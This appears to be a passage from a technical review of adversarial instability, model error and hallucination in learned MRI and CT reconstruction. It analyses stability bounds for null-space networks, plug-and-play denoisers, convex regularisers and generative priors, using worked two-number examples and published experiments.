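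Zhang and colleagues perturbed knee scans from 15 coils at fourfold acceleration. They computed the perturbation with a single gradient step through CG-SENSE and limited the change in each pixel of the zero-filled image to 1/255 of the largest value. The change was invisible in that image, but the CG-SENSE reconstructions visibly failed. GRAPPA and compressed sensing also failed, although the perturbation was designed for CG-SENSE.

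They then attacked an entire unrolled network and passed the resulting perturbation through its components one at a time. A single learned unit left the image almost unchanged, while a single data-fidelity unit visibly degraded it. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the attack mainly exploits the data-fidelity units, and they attribute this to the *ill-conditioning* of the forward model, the large gap between its strongest and weakest responses.

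The evidence for this conclusion is a set of example images, and testing units separately does not show how they interact over ten repetitions. The limit on perturbation size also needs careful interpretation, because a perturbation can be much smaller in the zero-filled image than at the sensor. In the two-sensor example, where Aᵀy corresponds to the zero-filled image, an error of 0.02 in the weak reading changes Aᵀy by only (0.0002, −0.0002). The resulting error in the answer is 5,000 times as large as the perturbation measured in Aᵀy, but 71 times as large as the perturbation measured at the sensor. Still, the experiment shows that an attack can work through the forward model alone, and that some instability in learned reconstruction would remain even if the learned part were perfect.

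### A wrong forward model

Exact correction produces agreement with the forward model in the software, which may differ from what the scanner does. Let A be the true rule and Â the assumed one. The measurements are y = Ax + e, and an output that fits them exactly under the assumed rule satisfies Âx̂ = y. Subtracting Âx from both sides gives

Â(x̂ − x) = (A − Â)x + e.

The term (A − Â)x acts like a perturbation of the measurements. For the earlier sensor, which actually weights the second number by 1.1, this term equals 0.1 when the true values are (3,1). The output's sum is therefore wrong by 0.1 even though the residual is zero.

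Unlike noise, model error grows with the signal, so the same faulty weight causes an error of 1 for the pair (30,10). It also recurs in every scan, so averaging repeated scans does not remove it.

Weak sensors magnify model error just as they magnify an attack. Suppose the second sensor's true weights are 0.015 and −0.005, but the software assumes 0.01 and −0.01. For (3,1) the sensor reads 0.04, and the reconstruction that exactly matches the measurements is again (4,0). An error of 0.005 in each of two weights does as much damage as the deliberate perturbation above. The stored forward model therefore needs protection too, since an attacker who can edit it does not have to touch the network or the measurements.

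Some model errors leave a residual. For example, if two sensors that should agree return 4 and 4.1, no signal fits both readings exactly. The residual shows that something is wrong, but not whether the cause is the model, the hardware or an attacker. An error leaves no residual if some signal could have caused the same change in the measurements, as with the two errors in this section.

In multi-coil MRI, software has to estimate part of the forward model, as Zhang and colleagues note, because nobody knows the sensitivity of each coil exactly. Bhadra and colleagues simulated a modelling error by adding random phase errors to the k-space data of brain images, assuming a simplified single-coil scanner with threefold undersampling. They reconstructed the images with a trained network, a total-variation method and an untrained network fitted to each scan. In one example, all three methods produced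 the same distinct false structure. Since the methods have very different priors, the likely source was the faulty data they shared, and their analysis confirmed that the false structure was not in the null space.

### Sensitivity in the null space

Even with trusted measurements and a correct forward model, the output can still change in the null space. In the earlier example of a network that nearly swaps the two numbers, the single sensor's reading might move from 4 to 4.1 while the output moves from (3, 1) to (1.05, 3.05). Both outputs fit their readings exactly, so the forward model controls little of this change.

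The change splits into two components:

(−1.95, 2.05) = (0.05, 0.05) + (−2, 2).

The forward model determines the first component, which is the smallest change that can fit the new reading. The second component is 40 times as long, lies in the null space, and comes entirely from the learned component. To produce the second component in a null-space network, N would have to magnify a change in its input at least 40 times, and nothing in the architecture prevents that.

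Saberi and colleagues prove a bound on the change in the measured part for unrolled networks such as MoDL in multi-coil MRI. Let x be the network's output for clean measurements and x̃ its output after a perturbation w. Their Theorem 3.1 states that

‖A(x̃ − x)‖ ≤ C‖w‖.

The constant C depends on several properties of the forward model, on the penalty weight, on the number of repetitions and on the Lipschitz constant of the learned component. The proof shows how these combine. It tracks the difference between the clean and the perturbed run from one repetition to the next. If the predicted measurements differ by d after one repetition, they differ by at most β‖w‖ + αd after the next, where α is proportional to the learned component's Lipschitz constant. After K repetitions this gives

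C = β(1 − αᴷ)/(1 − α) + αᴷ.

With β = 1 and ten repetitions, C is about 2 if α = 0.5, but 2,047 if α = 2. The theorem therefore gives a useful bound only if the learned component is not too sensitive. Someone who controls the weights can make C as large as they like, but the guarantee for exact correction with clean measurements holds for any weights.

The theorem also requires every image pattern to affect the measurements. The proof uses the inequality ‖x‖ ≤ ‖Ax‖/σ, where σ is the smallest factor by which A scales any pattern. If A has a null space, σ is zero and the bound is infinite, so the theorem doesn't cover the single sensor in the two-number example or single-coil MRI with skipped frequencies. Where the theorem applies, the same inequality limits the change in the whole image to C‖w‖/σ. For σ = 0.01, the image could therefore change by up to 100 times as much as its predicted measurements.

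Saberi and colleagues write that the theorem implies a large error at the frequencies the scanner skipped. This follows only if the attack changed the image a lot, because the theorem just limits the error at the recorded frequencies. In their experiments, worst-case attacks on the knee scans in the test set did change the outputs a lot, and far more at the skipped frequencies than at the recorded ones. They base a defence on this imbalance.

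This result is compatible with the finding that attacks exploit the data-fidelity units. In multi-coil MRI, the recorded data contain some evidence about the skipped frequencies, because each coil's sensitivity pattern mixes neighbouring frequencies. Where that evidence is weak, the data-fidelity step can magnify a perturbation before the learned component adds anything.

### False detail that contradicts the measurements, and false detail that agrees with them

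Haltmeier and Hwang define their two kinds of hallucination more exactly. Let h be a feature that a method adds to the true signal x. If A(x + h) falls outside the set of predicted measurements that the noise level allows, h is a hallucination that contradicts the measurements. If A(x + h) falls inside this set but the measurements alone do not justify h, the hallucination agrees with them.

Whether an error contradicts the data depends on the noise. With the weak second sensor installed, adding (1,−1) to the true pair changes that sensor's reading by 0.02. This contradicts the data if the sensor is accurate to 0.01, but agrees with them if it is accurate only to 0.05.

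Exact correction leaves no hallucination that contradicts the measurements, but it can leave part of a false feature in the output. It turns the output (5,1), with the false feature (2,0), into (4,0), with the false feature (1,−1). The false feature now has half its original squared length and agrees with the measurements. The same can happen to a false line in an MRI image, because the line usually contains both frequencies that the scanner recorded and frequencies that it skipped. A system that corrects every output should therefore store the residual from before the correction, since that may be the only sign that the network went wrong.

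Bhadra and colleagues provide two error maps that show where each kind of error lies in an image. The *measurement-space hallucination map* is

A⁺(Ax̂ − y),

with the truncated pseudoinverse in place of A⁺ if the forward model has weak directions. It expresses the residual as an error in the image, so anyone with the measurements can compute it. The *null-space hallucination map* subtracts the true signal's unmeasured part from the output's unmeasured part. It requires the true signal.

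| Output, if the truth is (3,1) | Residual | Measurement-space map | Null-space map |
|---|---|---|---|
| (5,1) | −2 | (1,1) | (1,−1) |
| (4,0), after exact correction | 0 | (0,0) | (1,−1) |
| (1,3) | 0 | (0,0) | (−2,2) |
| (2,2), from the pseudoinverse | 0 | (0,0) | (0,0) |

The last row follows from a convention of Bhadra and colleagues, who set the null-space map to zero wherever the output's unmeasured part is zero, because a method that adds nothing there has not invented anything. The pair (2,2) is still wrong by 1 in each number. Buğday and colleagues define hallucination more broadly to include removing a feature that should be present, which matters when a tear or lesion has disappeared from a scan.

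Bhadra and colleagues used the null-space map to study how a network handles unfamiliar anatomy. They trained it on 2,500 slices of adult brains and tested it on 69 similar images and 69 images of children who had undergone epilepsy surgery. In each image they marked the regions where the map showed large, connected errors, then used the structural similarity index, on which 1 is a perfect match, to measure how closely the reconstruction matched the truth there.

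| Method | Adult brains, as in training | Children after surgery, new |
|---|---|---|
| Trained network | 0.84 | 0.75 |
| Total variation | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| Untrained network fitted to each scan | 0.73 | 0.76 |

The trained network's advantage on familiar images disappeared on the new ones. The comparison is rough, because each method's score comes from its own marked regions and the two test sets came from different scanners. But the result fits the algebra, since the measurements do not constrain the null space and accuracy there depends on how well the prior suits the patient.

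Iagaru and colleagues object that a hospital cannot compute the null-space map for a new patient, because it would need the image it is trying to reconstruct. They also argue that a mathematical test alone cannot determine which features count as hallucinations. A feature that does not strictly fit the data may be unacceptable for measuring tissue but still help a radiologist make a diagnosis.

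## Stability guarantees that also limit the learned component

Exact correction limits the measured part of an output's error, whatever the network does. To limit the whole error, a designer also has to know how strongly the learned component reacts to a change in its input, and how accurate it is when nobody interferes. If G is the complete reconstruction method and an attacker adds δ to the measurements y of a true signal x, then

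‖G(y + δ) − x‖ ≤ ‖G(y + δ) − G(y)‖ + ‖G(y) − x‖.

A small Lipschitz constant limits ‖G(y + δ) − G(y)‖, the change that the attack causes, but not ‖G(y) − x‖, the error before the attack. For example, the rule "split the reading equally" is very stable but wrong when the truth is (3,1).

### Null-space networks with a limited Lipschitz constant

A null-space network that starts from A⁺y returns

x̂ = A⁺y + Φ(A⁺y), where Φ = (I − A⁺A)N.

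Let L be the Lipschitz constant of Φ. When y changes by δ, the measured part of the output changes by A⁺δ and the unmeasured part by at most L‖A⁺δ‖. These changes are at right angles, so their squared lengths add:

‖change in x̂‖ ≤ √(1 + L²) · ‖A⁺‖ · ‖δ‖.

Here ‖A⁺‖ is the largest factor by which A⁺ can magnify a change in the readings, about 0.71 for the single sensor. The network that nearly swapped the two numbers had an L of 40, so for a change of 0.1 the bound is 2.83, which equals the distance its output moved in the earlier example. A network that always returns pairs with a ratio of three to one adds (1,−1) to a measured part of (2,2), so its L is only 0.5 and its bound for the same change is 0.08.

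Every convolutional network with finite weights and the usual activation functions has some finite L, so trained networks meet the assumption, but how large L is remains open. Schwab and colleagues suggest limiting L by penalising the product of the layers' norms during training, where a layer's norm is the largest factor by which it can magnify a change. This product is an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant of N, often a loose one. Ten layers with norms of 1.5 give a product of about 58, but the true constant may be much smaller, because the pattern one layer magnifies most need not be the one the next layer magnifies most. Schwab and colleagues expect the penalty to keep the constant "reasonably small", but leave numerical tests to future work.

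### Convergence as the noise vanishes

Schwab and colleagues proved the main theorem about null-space networks in 2018. They showed that a classical *convergent regularisation method* remains convergent when a Lipschitz null-space network is applied to its output. A convergent method takes the measurements and an upper bound ε on the length of the noise. For each signal in a stated class, the worst error that noise within this bound can cause must go to zero as ε does.

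The proof is short. Let f be the map from the starting image to the output, K its Lipschitz constant, and B the classical method. Suppose the true signal is one that f recovers from noise-free data, so that x = f(A⁺Ax). Then

‖x − f(B(y))‖ = ‖f(A⁺Ax) − f(B(y))‖ ≤ K‖A⁺Ax − B(y)‖.

The right-hand side goes to zero because the classical method converges to the measured part, A⁺Ax.

The condition x = f(A⁺Ax) restricts the theorem to signals that the network already reconstructs perfectly from clean data. For the network that has learned the ratio of three to one, this class contains (3,1) and (6,2) but not (1,3). If the true signal is (1,3), the output converges to (3,1) as the noise vanishes. Haltmeier and Hwang state the theorem for every choice of weights, so it must also hold for random or maliciously chosen ones. Different weights give a different class of signals, and the theorem offers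 no way to check whether a particular patient's signal belongs to it.

Even inside the class, a convergence guarantee does little to limit the damage from an attack of a given size. Suppose the output of the earlier network, which returned (3,1) for a reading of 4.00 and (1.005, 3.005) for 4.01, changes at a steady rate between those readings. Noise of 0.0001 then shifts the output by at most 0.03, and the shift shrinks with the noise, as the theorem requires, but an attacker who can add 0.01 to the reading can still swap the two numbers.

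Schwab and colleagues also prove a rate of convergence for signals that contain little of the patterns that A barely records. An exponent μ describes how strict this condition is. The worst error is at most a constant times ε^(2μ/(2μ+1)). For μ = 1 this is ε^(2/3), so the bound falls to a quarter when the noise falls to an eighth. But the constant in the proof is proportional to K, so a network with K = 280 has a bound 280 times as large as one with K = 1 at every noise level, although the rate is the same. The theorems also assume that ε is known and that the method adapts to it, but a hospital can estimate thermal noise much more easily than the strength of an attack.

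A bound for a fixed attack size does appear inside a later proof. Schwab, Antholzer and Haltmeier (2019), in *Big in Japan*, study *regularising networks*, which may also change the weakly measured part of the image. They start from a classical method B_α, whose setting α controls how strongly it suppresses weak patterns, and add a network N_α trained for that setting. If the perturbation has length at most ε, then

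‖x̂ − x‖ ≤ (1 + L)‖B_α‖ε + ‖x − B_αAx − N_α(B_αAx)‖,

where L bounds the Lipschitz constants of all the networks N_α. The last term is the error on clean data. Nothing in the inequality requires the noise to be random, so it covers attacks too.

The choice of α trades accuracy on clean data against robustness to perturbations. Of the two sensors from earlier, one reads the sum and the other reads a hundredth of the difference. If B_α drops the difference, ‖B_α‖ is about 0.71, and with a network that infers the difference from the sum with L = 0.5, a perturbation of 0.1 adds an error of at most 0.11. But if the truth is (1,3) and the network has learned the opposite ratio, the error on clean data is 2.83. If B_α keeps the difference, no network is needed, but ‖B_α‖ is about 71 and the same perturbation can cause an error of 7.1.

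Schwab and colleagues tested the idea on simulated CT with 30 viewing angles and images of 128 × 128 pixels. The classical method kept only the patterns that the scanner measured well (796 of them in the examples they show), and the network filled in the others. On 250 test images with 2% or 5% random noise, the combination gave lower errors than the classical method alone or a null-space network, which cannot repair a pattern that A records weakly. They did not test attacks, and they give no value for L, so the size of the bound is unknown. Their convergence theorem also requires the networks to approach a single null-space network as α shrinks. They consider this reasonable for their way of training but say it needs more research.

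### Contraction and the fixed points of plug-and-play methods

A plug-and-play method returns the image at which its iteration settles, so a bound has to follow a perturbation through every step. Let T_y be one full step with measurements y. Suppose that T_y shrinks the distance between any two images to at most q times its previous value, with q below 1. This q is the *contraction factor*, and it guarantees that the iteration settles at a single image x* with T_y(x*) = x*, wherever it starts. Suppose also that changing the measurements by δ changes the result of one step by at most c‖δ‖. If x̃ is the image at which the perturbed iteration settles, then

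‖x̃ − x*‖ = ‖T_{y+δ}(x̃) − T_y(x*)‖

≤ ‖T_{y+δ}(x̃) − T_y(x̃)‖ + ‖T_y(x̃) − T_y(x*)‖

≤ c‖δ‖ + q‖x̃ − x*‖.

Moving the last term to the left gives

‖x̃ − x*‖ ≤ c‖δ‖/(1 − q).

The iteration provably converges with both q = 0.9 and q = 0.99, but the perturbation can grow to 10c times its size in the first case and 100c times in the second. If each step ends with exact correction in the two-number example, c is 0.71. An attack of 0.1 could then move the answer by up to 0.71 for q = 0.9 and by up to 7.1 for q = 0.99, which is more than twice the length of (3,1).

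The bound can also be quite tight. For the denoiser that moves every pair to the nearest pair with a ratio of three to one, q is about 0.45. An attack of 0.1 moves the answer by 0.08, and the bound is 0.13.

When A has a null space, only the denoiser can contract distances within it. The pairs (3,1) and (1,3), which are 2.83 apart, both fit a reading of 4, so exact correction, a penalty step and a gradient step on the data-fidelity term all leave them unchanged. The denoiser in the example leaves (3,1) unchanged and moves (1,3) to (1.8, 0.6), which exact correction then moves to (2.6, 1.4), reducing the distance between the pairs to 0.57.

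The best-known convergence theorem for trained denoisers does not cover this case. Ryu, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Plug-and-Play Methods Provably Converge with Properly Trained Denoisers*, analyse a gradient step of size α on ½‖Ax − y‖² followed by a denoiser H. They do not require H to contract. They assume instead that the correction it makes, H(x) − x, has a Lipschitz constant of at most r. The contraction factor of the full step is then at most

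max(|1 − αm|, |1 − αM|) · (1 + r),

where m and M are the smallest and largest values of s², and s is the factor by which A scales a pattern. With a null space m is zero, the entry |1 − αm| equals 1, and the theorem cannot give a factor below 1.

Adding a weak sensor to cover the null space barely helps. The sensor that reads a hundredth of the difference makes m = 0.0002 and M = 2, so the theorem requires r < 2m/(M − m), or about 0.0002. A denoiser that satisfies this makes almost the same correction to every image, so it cannot remove noise that varies from one image to the next. Ryu and colleagues acknowledge that their assumption excludes super-resolution and compressed sensing, which includes most accelerated MRI.

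A Lipschitz assumption is also hard to meet in practice. Training software commonly uses *spectral normalisation*, which divides each layer's weights by an estimate of the layer's norm. When Ryu and colleagues trained a four-layer denoiser this way, the layers' norms should have been 1 but were 3.01, 2.96, 2.82 and 1.31, giving a product of about 33 instead of 1. The usual estimate treats a convolution as an ordinary matrix built from its filter weights, which understates how much the convolution can magnify an image. Ryu and colleagues replaced this estimate with a more accurate one. But Pritchard and Parhi (2026), in *Plug-and-Play Methods Provably Converge Even with Improperly Trained Denoisers*, point out that such estimates are iterative and that developers stop them early to save time. They regard the result as a heuristic rather than a guarantee.

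### Denoisers that contract by construction

An alternative is to build each layer so that no weights can break the limit. Shukla and Nair (2026), in *Provably Contractive and High-Quality Denoisers for Convergent Restoration*, stack 30 layers, each of which does the following to the current image x:

1. Mix it with the noisy image y to get (1 − α)x + αy, with a learned α between 0 and 1.
2. Transform the result into wavelets, shrink the fine-scale coefficients towards zero by learned amounts, and transform back.
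3. Apply a convolution whose norm is just below 1/(1 − α).

Mixing multiplies any difference in x by 1 − α, and shrinking the coefficients never increases it. With α = 0.3, the convolution may magnify differences by almost 1.43 without pushing the layer's total factor above 1. A Fourier transform of the convolution's filters gives its norm, and this value is exact if the image wraps around at its edges.

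The table gives average PSNR on CBSD68, a set of colour photographs, for three noise levels in grey levels.

| Denoiser | 15 | 25 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DnCNN with exactly normalised layers | 24.8 | 22.5 | 19.8 |
| D-DRS, an earlier provably limited denoiser | 30.1 | 27.5 | 24.1 |
| Shukla and Nair | 32.7 | 29.8 | 25.6 |
| DnCNN, unrestricted | 33.6 | 30.7 | 26.5 |
| Restormer, unrestricted | 33.9 | 30.9 | 26.7 |

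At a noise level of 15, normalising every layer of DnCNN, a standard convolutional denoiser, produced a network that removed almost no noise, since its output had a PSNR close to the noisy images' 24.6 dB or so. The new design recovers most of the lost performance. Over three colour test sets, its PSNR is 1.0 to 1.7 dB lower than that of Restormer, a larger transformer network, which corresponds to a mean squared error 27% to 47% higher.

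A denoiser that is slightly worse in a single pass can be better when a plug-and-play method applies it many times. When doubling the resolution of blurred photographs from CBSD68, Shukla and Nair obtained 25.6 dB with their restricted denoiser, 25.4 dB with DnCNN and 24.5 dB with Restormer. They also show runs in which the unrestricted denoisers diverged. With the restriction, their method still does worse than some methods that don't use a denoiser this way. In one deblurring test on photographs of buildings, it reached 26.3 dB and a diffusion-based method reached 28.3 dB.

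Shukla and Nair tested stability by perturbing the denoisers' inputs along the gradient of a loss. As the perturbation grew, the output of their network changed much less than the outputs of DnCNN and Restormer. They report this in a plot, without a table of values. They attacked only the denoiser, so the result does not show how much a complete reconstruction changes when someone perturbs the measurements.

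The proof is also narrower than the claim that a perturbation never grows. It varies x while holding the noisy image y fixed, but an attack on a denoiser changes y, which enters every layer. Suppose α = 0.5 in all 30 layers and the perturbation changes both the starting x and y by d. Each layer can then add almost another d to the difference, so the same reasoning allows a change of nearly 31d after 30 layers. Some weights come close to this limit. If the convolution only scales the image, each layer nearly adds y to x in the coarse patterns. No sensible training would produce such a network, and the perturbation test suggests that this one behaves far better, but the proof does not exclude it. The gap also affects plug-and-play use, since every iteration gives the denoiser a new noisy image.

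For full-sized photographs, Shukla and Nair also run the network on overlapping patches of 64 × 64 pixels and blend the results. At their default spacing, most pixels lie in four patches, so changing one of these pixels changes the input to four runs. A proof for one patch therefore does not establish how the blended image will change.

Even when q is guaranteed to be below 1, the resulting bound can be too weak to be useful. If every layer had a factor of 0.999, the whole network would have a factor of about 0.97, and the fixed-point bound would multiply c by 34. A strongly contractive denoiser would give a better bound, but it would also have to pull all images closer together, including clean ones that should stay different, so it could not leave both (3,1) and (6,2) unchanged.

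### Learned regularisers

A network can supply the penalty R(x) in the classical objective ‖y − Ax‖² + λR(x) instead of acting as a denoiser. If R is convex, stability follows from the convexity of the objective, regardless of how many layers the network has. A function is convex if its value at the midpoint of two images is never above the average of its values at those images. It is *strongly convex* with constant m if subtracting (m/2)‖x‖² leaves it convex.

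Let h be the change in the minimiser when y changes by δ. At a minimum the gradient of the objective is zero, and comparing that condition before and after the change gives

‖Ah‖² + (λm/2)‖h‖² ≤ ‖δ‖ · ‖Ah‖.

If R is convex but not strongly convex, m is zero and the inequality reduces to ‖Ah‖ ≤ ‖δ‖. The predicted measurements move no further than the readings did, but nothing limits the change in the null space. If several images tie for the lowest value, as in the TV-TV example with β = 1, a tiny perturbation may move the answer from one to another. Strong convexity removes the ties. Since ‖δ‖ · ‖Ah‖ − ‖Ah‖² is never more than ‖δ‖²/4, it follows that

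‖h‖ ≤ ‖δ‖/√(2λm).

With R(x) = ‖x‖² (so m = 2) and λ = 0.1, an attack of size 0.1 can move the answer by at most 0.16. In the two-number example, such an attack moves it by 0.07.

This bound holds at a fixed attack size and also covers the null space. A designer can guarantee the strong convexity it assumes exactly, by choosing a convex architecture for R and adding (m/2)‖x‖² to it. However, convexity limits what the penalty can express. If (3,1) and (1,3) are both plausible signals, a convex R must give their midpoint (2,2) a penalty no higher than the larger of theirs, even if no real signal looks like (2,2). For images, this means that a blurred average of two sharp alternatives can never receive a higher penalty than both of them.

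These guarantees reduce measured image quality moderately. In Shukla and Nair's denoising test on a standard set of grayscale photographs at a noise level of 25, CRR-NN, a learned convex regulariser, reached 28.1 dB, compared with 27.8 dB for their own contractive denoiser and 28.9 dB for DnCNN. In their plug-and-play deblurring test, CRR-NN reached 25.1 dB and the contractive denoiser reached 26.2 dB. WCRR, a weakly convex variant, scored only 0.1 dB higher than CRR-NN in that test.

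A penalty R is *weakly convex* if adding some multiple of ‖x‖² makes it convex. Such a penalty can have separate valleys, one around (3,1) and another around (1,3), which fits plausible images better. Pritchard and Parhi study denoisers that correspond exactly to penalties of this type. Their *learned proximal network* is the gradient of a convex function represented by a network. By a classical result, its output for a noisy input z minimises R(x) + ½‖x − z‖² for some penalty R, whatever the network's weights are. The plug-and-play iteration therefore converges even if training went badly, provided the network processes the whole image at once. Pritchard and Parhi note that the guarantee is lost when the network is applied to patches and the results are averaged, as earlier work did for large CT images.

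But such a denoiser can converge and still be extremely unstable. The construction allows activation functions with kinks, and for a single pixel it includes the convex function |z| + z²/4. The gradient of this function is z/2 + 1 for positive z and z/2 − 1 for negative z, so an input of 0.01 gives 1.005 and −0.01 gives −1.005. The Lipschitz constant is therefore infinite, even with ordinary weights. With smooth activation functions, the jump becomes a steep but finite slope. Convergence also doesn't determine which valley the iteration reaches, so a small change in y may send it to a different one.

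### Recovery with a generative prior

A generative prior replaces the penalty with a hard restriction. A trained generator turns a short list of numbers into an image, and the method searches the images it can produce for one that fits the measurements. Bora and colleagues gave the first widely used guarantee for this approach in 2017. Its central condition is that plausible signals must have distinguishable measurements. In a simple form, every two signals u and v in the generator's range S must satisfy

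‖A(u − v)‖ ≥ γ‖u − v‖

for some fixed γ above zero. The matrix A may have a large null space, as long as no two signals in S differ only by a null-space component.

If the truth x and the output x̂ both lie in S, the bound takes two steps. Their predicted measurements differ by at most the sum of the two residuals, and dividing by γ gives

‖x̂ − x‖ ≤ (‖y − Ax̂‖ + ‖y − Ax‖)/γ.

The user can compute the residual of the output, y − Ax̂, and y − Ax is the noise or attack. The bound therefore covers the whole error for a fixed attack size, including the error on clean data. It holds even if the search stops before finding the best fit, because a poor fit makes the residual larger.

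If S contains the pairs (3t, t), γ is 4/√10, or about 1.26. For an attack of size 0.1 and a perfect fit, the bound is 0.08, which equals the actual error.

The assumption that the truth lies in S is most likely to fail for unusual patients. If the truth is at a distance ρ from S, the same argument gives a bound that grows with ρ, and grows faster when γ is smaller. A generator that cannot produce a certain kind of lesion leaves it out of the reconstruction, and the residual may still be zero, as with (3,1) and (1,3).

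γ is also difficult to establish, because the condition concerns every pair of signals the generator can produce. Bora and colleagues proved that enough random Gaussian measurements satisfy a slightly relaxed version with high probability. Their theorem does not directly cover MRI or super-resolution, whose forward models are not random Gaussian matrices. A more expressive generator reduces the distance ρ but may also reduce γ. For example, adding the pairs (t, 3t) to S would make (1,3) recoverable in principle, but (3,1) and (1,3) give the same reading, so γ would fall to zero and the bound would become infinite.

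## Errors that no consistent method can rule out

The recovery bound for generative priors becomes infinite when two plausible signals produce the same measurement, as (3,1) and (1,3) do. Other methods have the same problem. When two different signals produce nearly the same measurements, a method either gets at least one of them wrong or has an output that changes sharply with small changes in its input. Several theorems state this precisely, under different assumptions about the method and the signals.

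### Accuracy against stability

Let G be any reconstruction method, with or without a learned component. Suppose it recovers two signals x and x′ from clean measurements with an error of at most η each. By the triangle inequality,

‖x − x′‖ ≤ ‖x − G(Ax)‖ + ‖G(Ax) − G(Ax′)‖ + ‖G(Ax′) − x′‖

≤ 2η + ‖G(Ax) − G(Ax′)‖.

The two outputs therefore differ by at least ‖x − x′‖ − 2η, while the two inputs differ by only ‖Ax − Ax′‖. Dividing gives a lower bound on the Lipschitz constant of G:

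L ≥ (‖x − x′‖ − 2η)/‖Ax − Ax′‖.

The pairs (3,1) and (1.05, 3.05) are 2.83 apart, but the single sensor reads 4 for the first and 4.1 for the second. A method that recovers both perfectly must have an L of at least 28. If it may be wrong by 0.5 on each, L must still be at least 18. A method with an L of 0.71 must be wrong by at least 1.38 on at least one of them. The rule "split the reading equally" has that L and is wrong by 1.41 on both, so no method with the same L could have a much smaller worst-case error on these pairs.

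Gottschling, Antun, Hansen and Adcock state this result as Theorem 4.5 of the published version of *The troublesome kernel* (SIAM Review, 2025). They use one number, η, as the upper limit on both the recovery errors and the gap between the measurements, and divide by η. In the example, η cannot be below 0.1, and the bound becomes 26. Their theorem also covers a method that recovers x well but returns something far from x when given the measurements of x′, even if that output is wrong.

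The derivation never uses the residual, so the bound also holds for methods whose outputs fit the measurements exactly. Gottschling and colleagues therefore conclude that neither enforcing AG(y) = y nor training with several sampling patterns prevents this kind of failure.

They also show the trade-off in an experiment. They trained three networks of the same design, with data-consistency layers inside, on 25,000 images of ellipses sampled at about 17% of their frequencies, using a different amount of noise in the training measurements for each network. They then tested the networks on an image that included lettering, which none of them had seen. The network trained with strong noise failed to reconstruct the lettering, while the other two reconstructed it accurately. But under worst-case perturbations of ten images, the network trained with strong noise was the most stable and the one trained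 on clean measurements was the least stable.

### False detail from a stable method

A reconstruction method G can avoid instability by giving similar outputs for similar measurements, but it may then add detail that isn't there. Suppose a detail d changes the measurements by at most δ, and G reconstructs x + d from clean measurements with an error of at most δ. By Theorem 4.1 of *The troublesome kernel*, if d is absent and the noise is at most δ, G still outputs x + d, up to an error of (1 + 2L)δ, where L is the Lipschitz constant of G. This is because the noisy measurements of x differ from the clean measurements of x + d by at most 2δ, so the output can change by at most 2Lδ.

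The earlier network that always returns a ratio of three to one is an example, and its L is only 0.79. When the truth is (1,3), its false detail is (2,−2), and no increase in stability would remove it.

To test this on brain scans, Gottschling and colleagues trained a network on about 1,200 images and one more image with two drawings added. One drawing, a Mickey Mouse figure, lay in the null space of the forward model, which kept a fifth of the frequencies. The other, a thumb, changed the measurements substantially. Given measurements of the same brain without either drawing, the network added Mickey Mouse but not the thumb. A simulated CT scan with 50 viewing angles gave a similar result for lettering that barely affected the projections.

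The drawings were designed to meet the theorem's conditions, so these tests show the mechanism but not how often it occurs with real anatomy. The null space is certainly large enough for it to occur. A 256 × 256 pixel image has 65,536 unknowns, and if the scanner records a quarter of the frequencies, the null space has 49,152 dimensions.

Theorem 4.3 shows that any finite set of test images a method reconstructs accurately belongs to infinitely many larger classes in which the method makes an error on every other image. Each of these errors is nearly the same chosen, almost invisible detail. The proof builds such a class by adding versions of the detail to one of the test images. Good test scores alone therefore cannot rule out hallucinations. But the theorem doesn't establish that brain scans form such a class, and someone who knows the class can avoid the problem. The accompanying algorithm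 does so by choosing a different network for each input.

Fitting the training data closely can also keep a method from reaching the smallest possible worst-case error. Suppose (3,1) and (1,3) are both possible and both give a reading of 4. Answering (2,2) gives the smallest possible worst-case error, 1.41. A network trained only on (3,1) learns to answer (3,1), which gives a training error of zero but a worst-case error of 2.83. Theorem 4.10 extends this to general linear forward models. For some classes of signals, any method that is not too sensitive and has a small enough training error must have a larger worst-case error than the smallest possible.

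### How likely the failures are

Theorem 4.6 of *The troublesome kernel* shows that random noise can trigger such failures with nonzero probability. The theorem covers every continuous method and every noise distribution that gives each region nonzero probability.

The probability depends on the noise. Suppose the sensor reads 4 and a network gives the wrong pair whenever noise raises the reading by 0.1 or more. With Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.05, this happens 2.3% of the time. With a standard deviation of 0.02, it happens about once in 3.5 million readings, although the theorem holds in both cases.

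The same theorem gives a probability as close to 1 as desired, but for Gaussian noise whose mean is the harmful perturbation. This describes an attack, or a systematic fault in the scanner, with a little random noise added. In Theorem 4.7, the spread of the noise can shrink as the number of measurements grows, but the probability still approaches 1 only if the mean is close to the harmful perturbation.

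Two examples accompany the theorems. In one, zero-mean noise caused a heart MRI network to delete a feature of the image. In the other, Gottschling and colleagues used noise centred on a perturbation computed for a different image, and a network called AUTOMAP produced severe artifacts. A systematic error can therefore harm images it was not designed for. For ordinary thermal noise, the first example is better evidence than the theorem, but it covers only one image.

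### Realistic outputs and random sampling

In *The Perception-Robustness Tradeoff in Deterministic Image Restoration*, Ohayon, Michaeli and Elad (2024) derive a different limit by considering the distribution of a method's outputs. They require the outputs to be statistically indistinguishable from real images and to fit the measurements. A method meets both requirements perfectly only if its output-measurement pairs have the same distribution as the true signal-measurement pairs.

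Let W be the Wasserstein distance between these two distributions, which is roughly the average distance by which someone would have to move the pairs of one to turn it into the other. If the measurements do not determine the signal, Theorem 4.1 of Ohayon and colleagues states that every deterministic method satisfies

L ≥ m₁/√W − m₂

whenever W is below a chosen cap. The positive constants m₁ and m₂ depend on the problem and the cap, but not on the method. As W approaches zero, L has to grow without limit.

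Suppose that half of all patients have a ratio of 3:1 and half a ratio of 1:3, and that readings vary around 4. Realistic outputs would show both ratios equally often near every reading. But a deterministic method returns only one pair per reading, so it can show both ratios only by alternating between them, perhaps with 3:1 at 4.00, 1:3 at 4.01 and 3:1 again at 4.02. L is already about 280 at this spacing, and finer alternation would match the true distribution better but increase L further. Splitting each reading equally would be stable and consistent, but it would give a 1:1 ratio, which no patient has.

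Ohayon and colleagues tested 14 super-resolution networks that enlarge photographs fourfold, using 100 test images and three ways of shrinking them. They attacked each input, changing no pixel by more than one grey level, and divided the change in the output by the change in the input. The average of this ratio is a lower bound on L. As a stand-in for W, they estimated a distance between features that an image classifier extracts from 46,500 pairs of patches. Networks with a lower estimated distance tended to have a higher ratio under all three ways of shrinking. The main plots omit networks far from the trend, though an appendix includes them. The networks also differ in design and training, so the comparison supports the theorem but does not isolate the cause of the trend.

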